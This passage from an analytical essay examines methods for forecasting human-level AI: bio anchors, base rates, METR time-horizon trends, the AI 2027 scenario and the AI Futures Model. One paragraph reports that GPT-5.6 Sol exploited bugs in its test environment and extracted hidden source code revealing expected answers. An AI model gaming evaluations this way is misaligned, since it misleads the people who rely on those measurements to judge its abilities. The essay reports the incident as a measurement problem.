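At the lowest growth rate, someone who cannot choose between the anchors can say almost nothing about whether AI will arrive this century or next. At tenfold growth, which is close to what Crox and Alexander report for recent years, the anchors give dates that span less than two decades. Faster growth narrows the span because developers pass through the whole range of possible requirements sooner, even though the requirement itself is just as uncertain.

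A mistake about growth can shift the forecast date much more. GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train, so a requirement of 10³³ was ten orders of magnitude away in 2020. Closing that gap would take 25 years at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, but ten years at 1.0. At the slower rate, a forecaster would have to overestimate the requirement a millionfold to make the same 15-year error. Yet Cotra's critics argued mostly about the comparisons with nematodes and brains, and few mentioned algorithms.

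It was also hard to notice this by experimenting with the model. In 2022, Alexander changed the weights on the anchors, cut the spending limit to a tenth, lowered economic growth, slowed the fall in prices and sped up the progress in algorithms. The median moved by only about 13 years, to roughly 2065. Some of his changes brought the date forward and others pushed it back, so they partly cancelled out, which made the model look robust. Changing one input at a time would have revealed more. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out at the time that Cotra had also used single values instead of ranges for how fast prices would fall and algorithms would improve. The model's range of dates was therefore too narrow, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect.

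The formula also assumes steady growth, which probably won't last. Crox expects the present pace to be sustainable only until around 2030, when the data centres for the next generation of models would cost a single company hundreds of billions of dollars. If growth then falls from 1.0 to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, and human-level AI needs a thousand times more computing power than developers have by 2030, they'll need another 15 years instead of three. The anchors therefore matter much more if human-level AI arrives after growth slows than if it arrives before.

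Cotra made a similar point when a reader asked why her 2022 forecast gave a probability of almost 4% a year to the late 2030s but only 1% a year to the 2040s. She replied that spending was rising quickly from a low base and that this would be hard to keep up once training runs cost tens of billions of dollars. The reader agreed that growth would slow at some point but doubted that anyone could be so sure it would happen around 2040.

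### Whether the brain is a useful guide

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, rejected Cotra's method altogether in December 2021. He thought the roboticist Hans Moravec had already tried it and failed. In 1988, Moravec estimated from the workings of the retina that the brain does about 10¹³ operations a second. He calculated that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010, and expected human-level AI then. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

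One explanation, based on Cotra's model, is that Moravec counted the computing power needed to run a mind but left out the computing power needed to train it. Yudkowsky thought that adding training only replaced one irrelevant number with another. In his view, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. A forecaster can graph the first but knows very little about the other two. He also pointed out that brains run on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that AI will match people once computers can draw 20 watts.

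Cotra did allow for growing knowledge by assuming that the computation needed halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky replied that this rate could not describe past progress. If algorithms had improved only that fast, researchers using the methods of 2006 could have built a professional-level Go program with 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players a decade later. He thought this absurd, because the methods of 2006 would not have worked with anything like that little computing power. He also argued that because researchers' knowledge rarely shrinks, an estimate of the computation needed based on today's methods will usually be too high, and AI will arrive earlier than the estimate implies.

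Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, had summarized the model in plain language in *Forecasting Transformative AI* and called it the forecast he found most informative. He replied to Yudkowsky that the model was meant to set bounds on the date rather than pinpoint a year. Cotra had described one expensive way to build transformative AI. By the time anyone could afford it, someone would probably have used either that method or a cheaper one, so the model gives a rough latest date even if nobody ever trains an AI that way. On the comparison with electricity, Karnofsky said he would take power consumption seriously if AI systems reliably improved as they used more of it, as they do with computation. He also defended Moravec's forecast of 2010 to 2020, which he found impressive compared with the common assumption in 1988 that human-level AI was too remote to think about.

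This defends the method well but the 2052 median less well. If the model gives a rough latest date, the chance that AI arrives after it should be well below 50%. Cotra knew this but still read the result as a central estimate, because she thought other considerations, such as a general reluctance to believe dramatic claims, roughly balanced the bias. No calculation in the model supports that judgement. The bound also fails if the expensive route doesn't work at all. Yudkowsky suspected that it wouldn't, and that the design behind GPT-3 would stop improving at around the level of GPT-4.

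Yudkowsky expected human-level AI earlier than Cotra did because he thought either existing methods would pay off sooner than she estimated or researchers would discover better ones in the meantime. Alexander thinks the first has happened. Progress since 2020 has come mostly from more computation and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra assumed, and no change has been too fundamental for her framework to accommodate. Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's dates were too late, but Alexander doesn't think he was right about the cause.

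*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) disputes that verdict, arguing that AI progress sped up because developers learned to improve answers by letting models reason for longer, which is the kind of discovery Yudkowsky had in mind. GPT-5 took perhaps ten times as much computation to train as GPT-4, or less, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander considers the discovery too small to count as a new paradigm. Yudkowsky never specified how big a change he meant, so it is hard to say who is right. He also declined to publish a probability distribution, so nobody can score his forecast and compare it with Cotra's.

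The reply also objects to averaging the anchors, because combining rough guesses can give a good estimate only if every guess has some connection to the truth. When five such guesses are each wrong by a factor of two, multiplying them typically gives a result wrong by a factor of four or five, because the errors partly cancel. But if an economist's growth forecast gave a tenth of its weight to the Second Coming and another tenth to the arrival of helpful aliens, the reply suggests, a sensible prime minister would stop trusting the rest of it, even if the two cancelled out. Alexander answers that the extreme anchors hardly matter in practice, since the date barely changes if he keeps only the one he finds most plausible, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days.

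However, removing the evolution anchor doesn't show that the remaining one is right. Nobody will know how much computation human-level AI requires until someone builds it. Alexander credits the model because its corrected version gives 2030, which matches what many forecasters now expect, but that is current opinion, not an outcome. Some of that opinion also comes from the model, because Kokotajlo has praised it and reportedly built on it, substituting his own estimate of the computation required. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that the original version of his group's AI Futures Model set the requirement using the length of coding tasks that AI could complete.

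### A check from base rates

In 2021, Davidson tried to estimate the chance of AGI without any account of how AI works. He asked what probability someone should give it if they knew only that researchers had been trying since 1956 and had not yet succeeded.

A standard method, Laplace's rule of succession, gives something that has failed *n* times in a row a 1 in (*n* + 2) chance of succeeding on the next attempt. If each year counts as an attempt, 64 failures by the end of 2020 imply a chance of about 20% by the end of 2036. But the rule would have given the researchers of 1956 a 50% chance of succeeding in their first year, which is far too high for such an ambitious project. Davidson therefore chose a lower starting chance based on how often people had achieved other ambitious goals in science and technology. If the chance in the first year was 1 in 300, the chance between 2021 and 2036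 is about 4%. He also tried counting attempts by the amount of research or computing power instead of by years, which gives more weight to recent decades. He settled on about 8% by 2036.

Cotra's 2020 model gave about 17% by the same year. The two estimates are close enough to suggest that her result did not depend entirely on strange assumptions about worms and genomes. Davidson's figure is also high enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the chance of AGI within 15 years is practically zero. The figure is much less useful for judging claims about 2030, because the method does not use any information about how well AI systems perform. With the same starting chance of 1 in 300, a calculation at the end of 2026 would again give about 4% for the following 16 years, since it would only add six more years without AGI, despite ChatGPT and everything after it.

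## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can do

Trend extrapolation relies almost entirely on what AI systems can already do, which a base rate like Davidson's ignores. The forecaster chooses a measure of ability, works out how fast it has been rising, and calculates when it will reach some important level. METR's time horizon has been the most popular measure since 2025, and it was a main input to the forecast behind *AI 2027*, the scenario in which AI takes over the work of its own developers during 2027.

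### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put together 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes a person nine minutes, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. Software scores all the answers.

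METR hired skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeeded. For 21 tasks that lacked a human timing, the researchers estimated the length themselves. Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its results:

*P*(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵝ)

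Here *t* is the length of the task, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon for the models in the paper. If a model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of five-hour tasks, the curve implies that it succeeds at about 20% of 25-hour tasks.

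METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and that AI agents usually finish them several times faster than people. People often misread the horizon as how long the AI can work alone. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

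### From seven months to four

Kwa and colleagues found that the longest 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025 (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240). OpenAI's o3, one of the newest models they tested, was above the trend line, a possible sign of faster growth. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a larger set of 228 tasks, and estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days, or 4.3 months, among models since 2023 (METR, 2026).

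The table combines figures from Kwa and colleagues, Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
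| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (interval 5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 to over 270 hours |

In April 2025, a forecaster who started from o3's time horizon of 110 minutes and assumed a doubling every seven months would have predicted about five hours for February 2026. A doubling every 4.3 months would have given about nine hours. METR's best estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, so the faster trend was closer, although five hours is just inside the uncertainty interval for that estimate.

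The last three rows of the table are much less reliable than the others. To measure a horizon, METR needs both tasks the model completes and tasks it fails, and it has few that are hard enough for the newest models. Only five of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, METR had timed people on only five and estimated how long the rest would take. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," David Rein of METR wrote about the Opus 4.6 result.

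Cheating made the GPT-5.6 Sol result even less reliable. In METR's (2026) tests, the model sometimes exploited bugs in the test environment instead of solving the problem. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its horizon is 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats those attempts. The gap is 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. METR does not consider either number a sound measure of the model's ability.

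Equal steps on this scale may not be equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily again. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through this easier range between GPT-4 and o1, so some of the apparent speed-up in 2023 and 2024 may be an artefact of the scale. The growth since then can't be explained this way, because every later record has been above 30 minutes.

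Other measures mostly support a real acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found one in three of its four measures, around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The exception was an index based on a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Developers have not focused recent training on conditions like those, so progress may have sped up mainly where they have focused their efforts.

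In November 2026, METR updated its measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that call for judgement than on programming. For example, METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

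### A worked extrapolation

To turn a time horizon into a date, a forecaster needs a starting point, a target and a doubling time:

months to wait = log₂(target ÷ current horizon) × months per doubling

The panel forecasts described earlier used 80% horizons, for which METR had published a result of 3.1 hours in spring 2026. If the target is a working year of 2,000 hours, the horizon would have to grow 645-fold, which is 9.3 doublings. That would take 37 months, until mid-2029, if each doubling takes four months, and 65 months, until autumn 2031, if each takes seven.

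A newer reading of METR's chart barely changes this. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the chart's latest 80% figure at about four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. The table shows the wait from both starting points, and for a target of three working years. In the last column, the first doubling takes four months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

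| Current 80% horizon | Target | Doublings | Four months each | Seven months each | Four months, then 10% less each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours | 1 working year | 9.3 | 37 months | 65 months | 25 months |
| 4 hours | 1 working year | 9.0 | 36 months | 63 months | 24 months |
| 3.1 hours | 3 working years | 10.9 | 44 months | 76 months | 27 months |
| 4 hours | 3 working years | 10.6 | 42 months | 74 months | 27 months |

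Tripling the target adds only six months to the wait at the faster steady pace and 11 months at the slower one. If all of METR's measurements were ten times too high, the wait would be 13 or 23 months longer. The doubling time matters more because any change to it affects every remaining doubling.

Nobody knows which doubling time will hold for the next three years. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the release of Time Horizon 1.1, estimates that recent growth is about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and expects it to slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the fast gains to developers spending more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, and argues that they can't keep increasing this spending as quickly once it takes up a large share of their computing budget. If doublings took four months for another year and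 then went back to seven, models would reach a one-year horizon in late 2030, 56 months after spring 2026.

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the trend themselves and predicted that AI would reach a 50% horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the horizon doubled every 4.3 months from o3's 110 minutes, AI would reach that length in August 2027, about a year before their earliest date.

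### Benchmark tasks and real work

All these calculations predict when AI will reach a given score on METR's tasks. An AI with a one-year horizon might still be unable to do a year of somebody's job, because METR's tasks, unlike most jobs, are self-contained and have clear instructions and answers that software can check. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks for "messiness", such as whether the situation changes during the work. They found that AI did worse on the messier tasks but improved about as fast on them as on the others. METR also found, according to its *Notes*, that the people who maintain a software project would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a standard automatic test.

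The human timings are also open to criticism. METR's testers were new to each task. When METR compared contractors with the regular maintainers of its own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix the same problems. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* also objects that the sample of testers was very small and biased towards METR's peers, and concludes that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

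This goes too far. If badly chosen testers made every task look twice as long as it is, every horizon would be twice too long, and correcting the error would make the forecast date later by one doubling time. The doubling time itself would be wrong only if the bias differed between long and short tasks. That is possible, since METR has so few human timings for long tasks, but Witkin's objection is stronger against the level of the horizon than against its growth.

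Naam has better evidence against extrapolating the growth. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often AI succeeds at tasks their staff give it. By Naam's calculation, it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's scale are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Some of this gap exists because newcomers take longer than experts, and METR's comparison suggests they could take ten times as long or more. A remaining factor of three or four would delay the date by less than a year at the recent pace.

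However, Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. If that continued, the gap would widen every month, and a constant correction to METR's figures would not make the forecast accurate. But five months is a short period, and staff choose which tasks to give to AI. If they hand over harder work as the models improve, the success rate at a given task length will rise less than the models' ability does. A fixed set of realistic tasks would avoid this problem, but the companies' records of everyday use don't provide one.

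### The acceleration built into *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI automates all programming at a leading company early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. The accompanying forecast used two methods. One extended METR's trend and gave a lot of weight to a curve like the one in the last column of the table above, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

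The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, criticized this assumption in June 2025 in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months (4 ÷ 0.1), and the starting point hardly matters. Suppose today's 80% horizon were 11 seconds instead of 3.1 hours. The wait for a one-year horizon would rise from 37 months to 77 with steady four-month doublings, but only from 25 months to 35 with accelerating ones. An early date therefore depends mostly on the assumption of acceleration and very little on METR's measurements.

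titotal also found that the curve fitted past data badly. A rough calculation shows the problem. Running the 10% curve backwards from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 gives a two-second horizon in early 2017, nearly two years before GPT-2 had one. A steady seven-month doubling gives mid-2018, which is also too early but much closer. METR's own comparison favours titotal, since an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, a curve that also reaches infinity on a fixed date. The later speed-up makes acceleration more plausible than it looked then, but one change of pace from seven months to four is not evidence that every doubling will be faster than the last.

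Lifland accepted several of the criticisms and revised the model, but still expected growth to speed up. People can carry out projects of almost any length if they have enough time. An AI that fully matched them would therefore have an unlimited horizon, and steady doubling never reaches infinity. This is a reasonable argument that growth must speed up at some point on the way to human-level AI. But it doesn't show when that will happen, and the date depends heavily on whether it begins at four hours or at four months. (titotal also doubted that anyone should base decisions on models like this, which is a separate question from whether they are accurate.)

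The group had also circulated a graph with the wrong curve, which put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. In August 2025 METR measured GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes, and a commenter on tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, called this strong evidence against the model. Lifland and Kokotajlo later acknowledged that the graph was wrong. The horizon had grown at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model that matched the scenario, so the GPT-5 result contradicted the graph but not the model.

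### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group replaced its forecast with the AI Futures Model, which combines the time-horizon trend with a projection of effective compute like the one in Cotra's model. The forecaster decides what time horizon AI would need to be an Automated Coder, meaning AI that a leading company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to choose. The forecaster then extends the trend to find how much effective compute goes with that horizon. As AI approaches this level, it speeds up programming and therefore research on algorithms, so effective compute grows faster and the Automated Coder arrives sooner.

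The authors give each input a range of values, run the model many times with values drawn from those ranges, and then adjust the result for whatever they think the model leaves out. The table shows how their median dates for the Automated Coder have moved since they adopted it.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
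| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The January dates were later than those in *AI 2027*. The group said this was mainly because it now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the programming. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved back towards earlier dates, partly because METR's revised data showed a faster trend and newly tested models had kept up with it. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

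Under the simple formula, if the horizon starts at 3.1 hours and doubles every 5.5 months, it will reach three years in 60 months. Changing only the target shortens the wait to 51 months, changing only the doubling time shortens it to 44, and changing both shortens it to 37. The choice of target was based on a personal impression of one model, yet it accounts for about a third of the total reduction.

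By August the forecasters had become unhappy with time horizons as the main input. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lists "huge weaknesses" in the method, including the disagreement about acceleration that titotal had raised and the fact that nobody knows which horizon, if any finite one, corresponds to an Automated Coder. The forecasters added two alternatives, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other, which they prefer, on how much AI speeds up those companies' programmers.

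A simplified version of the programming method uses three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. He assumed that the gain over working without AI (the speed-up minus one) doubled every five months. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

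The starting speed-up is very uncertain, however. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff estimated a speed-up of about four times, but people may well exaggerate how much a tool helps them. With the other two numbers unchanged, raising the starting speed-up from 1.04 to 4 moves the forecast from spring 2030 to September 2027.

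All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be more encouraging if different people had set the inputs for each method, but the same three authors chose the thresholds and growth rates for all of them, and they knew roughly what date they expected.

Their 80% intervals show the uncertainty better than their medians do. In August, Kokotajlo's ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. The two men work together, use the same model and have seen much the same evidence, but Lifland thought there was a one-in-ten chance that the wait would be longer than 44 years. Thomas Kwa of METR, who led the time-horizon paper, built a simpler version of the model with eight inputs and estimated that AI would do 99% of the work of AI research by around 2032.

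### How closely events have followed the scenario

*AI 2027* has also served its authors as a forecasting tool, because they can compare the pace of real events with the pace in the story. Their first estimate, in February 2026, was the 65% mentioned earlier, and by August they thought 70–90% was about right.

The results behind the average vary widely. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, and the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months late, but its annual revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. The 65% figure comes from grouping the predictions by subject before averaging. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%.

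In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence over the course of 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 80%, from mid-2027 to autumn 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the 65% projection was somewhat too early because they expected companies' computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future. Adjusting for this, they projected that the period would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

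This method assumes that a forecast whose ordinary early predictions were roughly right will also be roughly right about its extraordinary later ones. For 2025, *AI 2027* predicted better benchmark scores, higher revenue and unreliable AI agents, but people who expected human-level AI much later made similar predictions. A score of 65% or even 90% on those predictions is therefore weak evidence that AI will automate AI research within a year or two.

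Most people doubted the part of the scenario in which AI speeds up AI development, and the first evidence about it came in November 2026. METR had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic studying its research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on its index of benchmark scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI was responsible for most of the increase. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule.

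Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the forecasters' own model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. In response, the forecasters kept only the simulated histories that matched the new figure. In those, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. This is an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers working without AI. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and all the forecasters now think 2027 is likely if nobody deliberately slows development.

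A model that gave so little probability to what happened is probably flawed, and selecting its few successful runs doesn't fix it. The authors looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. TheZvi puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and warns that small differences in acceleration can change the date a lot.

The evidence for the speed-up is also hard to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the most important data removed from the published report, on the grounds that it would help competitors. The cause is also disputed. METR is confident that Anthropic had not started expanding its training compute faster, but Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. If AI caused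 the acceleration, better AI should speed up progress further, but if spending caused it, progress will slow when spending stops growing so fast.

### When a trend changes speed

Another measure of AI progress changed pace even more abruptly in 2026. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. The model's loss is its average prediction error on text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. In November, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the loss of the company's models since 2022. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the newest models. If these figures use natural logarithms, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 means that the typical probability the model assigns to the correct token rises from about 40% to 47%.

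TheZvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025. It began to fall again with GPT-5.3 in early 2026 and was far lower by GPT-6.2. A forecast that extended the trend at the end of 2025 would have been badly wrong within months.

The change may be partly an illusion. TheZvi reports that Ord suspects the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI used only a small amount of test material, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o it changed how it divides text into tokens, which can alter the loss even if a model is no better. TheZvi doubts that this explains the pattern, and the new way of dividing text, at least, came well before the steep fall.

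OpenAI's explanation for the faster fall gives little reason to simply extrapolate the new rate. The company attributes the fall mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Gains from a few research successes could run out, though OpenAI also thinks AI could bring many further advances as soon as 2027.

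Loss and time horizons can also suggest very different rates of progress over the same period. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the 50% time horizon rose from four minutes to about six hours because developers trained similar base models to reason and use tools. A forecaster who watched only OpenAI's pretraining loss over those years would have thought that progress had stalled.

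## Why progress can be expected without a date

Trends in AI change speed without much warning, and forecasters disagree about which trend to follow, so nobody can reliably predict when human-level AI will arrive. Some people argue that they can know it will probably arrive without knowing when. Two of the best known are Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

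### Easy and hard calls

*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that it can be easy to see that a technology is coming but is usually hard to say when. Its main example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who was the first to predict nuclear chain reactions. In 1939 he wrote a letter warning the United States about nuclear weapons. He was right, but he could not have known that the first bomb would be ready for testing in six years.

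People have both overestimated and underestimated how long a technology would take. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, according to MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* They flew two years later. (The book's website has him saying a thousand years.) For the past fifty years, people have said that fusion power is twenty years away. The sun shows that fusion is possible, and researchers have worked on several designs for decades. Someone who predicted fifty years ago that fusion power would eventually arrive may still be right, but it hasn't arrived yet. The prediction that human-level AI will eventually arrive could also come true after a short or long wait, so on its own it is no reason to expect human-level AI soon.

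MIRI also claims that scientists have been much better at judging whether a technology is feasible than at predicting when it will arrive. Nuclear energy is a difficult case for this claim. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, recalls that Ernest Rutherford dismissed energy from atomic fission as "moonshine" in 1933. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. Both were leading experts who misjudged feasibility, but they did so by denying that something could be done. It is safer to say that something is possible, especially when nature already provides an example, as birds did for flight and brains do for intelligence.

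Hard forecasts sometimes succeed. Kurzweil's chess forecast worked because the target, the strength of the human champion, was known. Nobody knows the equivalent target for human-level AI. Researchers have found scaling laws, which relate a model's prediction error to the computing power and data used to train it, but MIRI points out that nobody can tell from these laws what a model with a given error will be able to do. Yudkowsky thinks the timing of such developments can rarely be predicted with confidence more than a year or two ahead, and his *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) gives a similar limit of two or three years.

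### The premises

The argument for expecting human-level AI without predicting when it will arrive has four premises: it is physically possible, many people are trying to build it, they have several approaches to try, and researchers have overcome earlier obstacles.

Few researchers dispute that human-level AI is possible, since the human brain is a physical object. In a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, many researchers doubted current methods. Even so, according to the report's chapter on robots and other AI with bodies, there seem to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to human-level performance (AAAI, 2025). Human-level AI could still be too expensive or complicated to build.

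MIRI described an AI effort involving tens of billions of dollars and tens of thousands of researchers and engineers, and the spending is now far higher. More people trying more ideas should find working ones sooner, although they may also use up the easy ideas first.

MIRI does not claim that today's language models will lead to AI smarter than people. If scaling them up stops working, it expects companies to put more effort into other methods. Yudkowsky guesses that developers need between zero and two more advances as important as the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, to build AI smarter than people. But the same companies would pay for most of the work on other methods, so if language models disappointed investors, that money might disappear too.

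Twenty years ago, researchers who thought advanced AI was remote could point to its failures at image recognition, translation, programming and the game of Go. AI now does all of these. Yudkowsky cautions, however, that when AI first does something impressive, it is often because the task was easier than people had thought. In his view, Deep Blue's victory in 1997 mostly showed that a computer could play great chess without anything like general intelligence. He considered the Go result more significant because its methods were more general. Some obstacles have also lasted longer than expected, such as the rare errors of self-driving cars. The record is therefore good evidence that AI will keep acquiring new abilities, but weaker evidence about how many more it needs to match people.

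### A constant-chance model

A simple model shows how someone can be fairly confident that human-level AI will arrive and still have little idea when. Suppose that in every year in which it has not yet arrived, it has the same chance *p* of arriving. Then:

*P*(arrival within *n* years) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

median wait = ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

| Chance each year | Median wait | Within 10 years | Within 25 years | Within 50 years |
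|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 18% | 40% | 64% |
| 5% | 14 years | 40% | 72% | 92% |
| 10% | 7 years | 65% | 93% | 99% |
| 20% | 3 years | 89% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Someone who thinks the yearly chance of human-level AI arriving could be anywhere from 2% to 20% can only put the median wait between 3 and 34 years, which is close to having no date. They should still think it is at least 64% likely to arrive within 50 years.

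The model also shows why the date may stay unclear until the end. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay compares the situation to rolling a 20-sided die until it lands on 1. This takes 20 rolls on average, and just before the winning roll the player still correctly expects to need 20 more, with no warning that the next roll will be a 1.

Most of the confidence comes from the 2% minimum, which is an assumption. With a yearly chance of 0.5%, arrival within 50 years would be 22% likely. The four premises are reasons to think the chance isn't that low, but nobody can calculate a minimum from them. A sceptic who sees a one-in-five chance that no method people try this century will work should also multiply every figure in the table by 0.8, which reduces the 64% to 51%.

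The yearly chance probably won't stay constant, either. It should rise as developers gain computing power and knowledge, and fall if money runs out. Forecasters would also revise their estimates as years passed without human-level AI. Suppose a forecaster starts by treating the four rates in the table as equally likely. The chance of arrival is then about 9% in the next year and 89% within 50 years. If ten years pass without human-level AI, the higher rates become less likely, and the chance for the following year falls to about 5.5%. The chance within the next 50 years falls only to 82%. Ten years without human-level AI is therefore much stronger evidence against early arrival than against eventual arrival.

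### Which signals are robust

Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish what is known about AI's direction from what is known about its timing. They rate six kinds of evidence for consistency and independence.

| Signal | Robustness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | Ability requires more than computing power |
| Investment | High | Markets can be irrational |
| Direction in which forecasts have moved | High | Definitions differ and participants may be biased |
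| Scaling laws continuing to hold | Medium | New designs or training methods could break them |
| Specific dates | Low | No track record, and very sensitive to assumptions |
| Forecasts of economic effects | Low | Disciplines disagree, and nobody knows how fast AI will spread |

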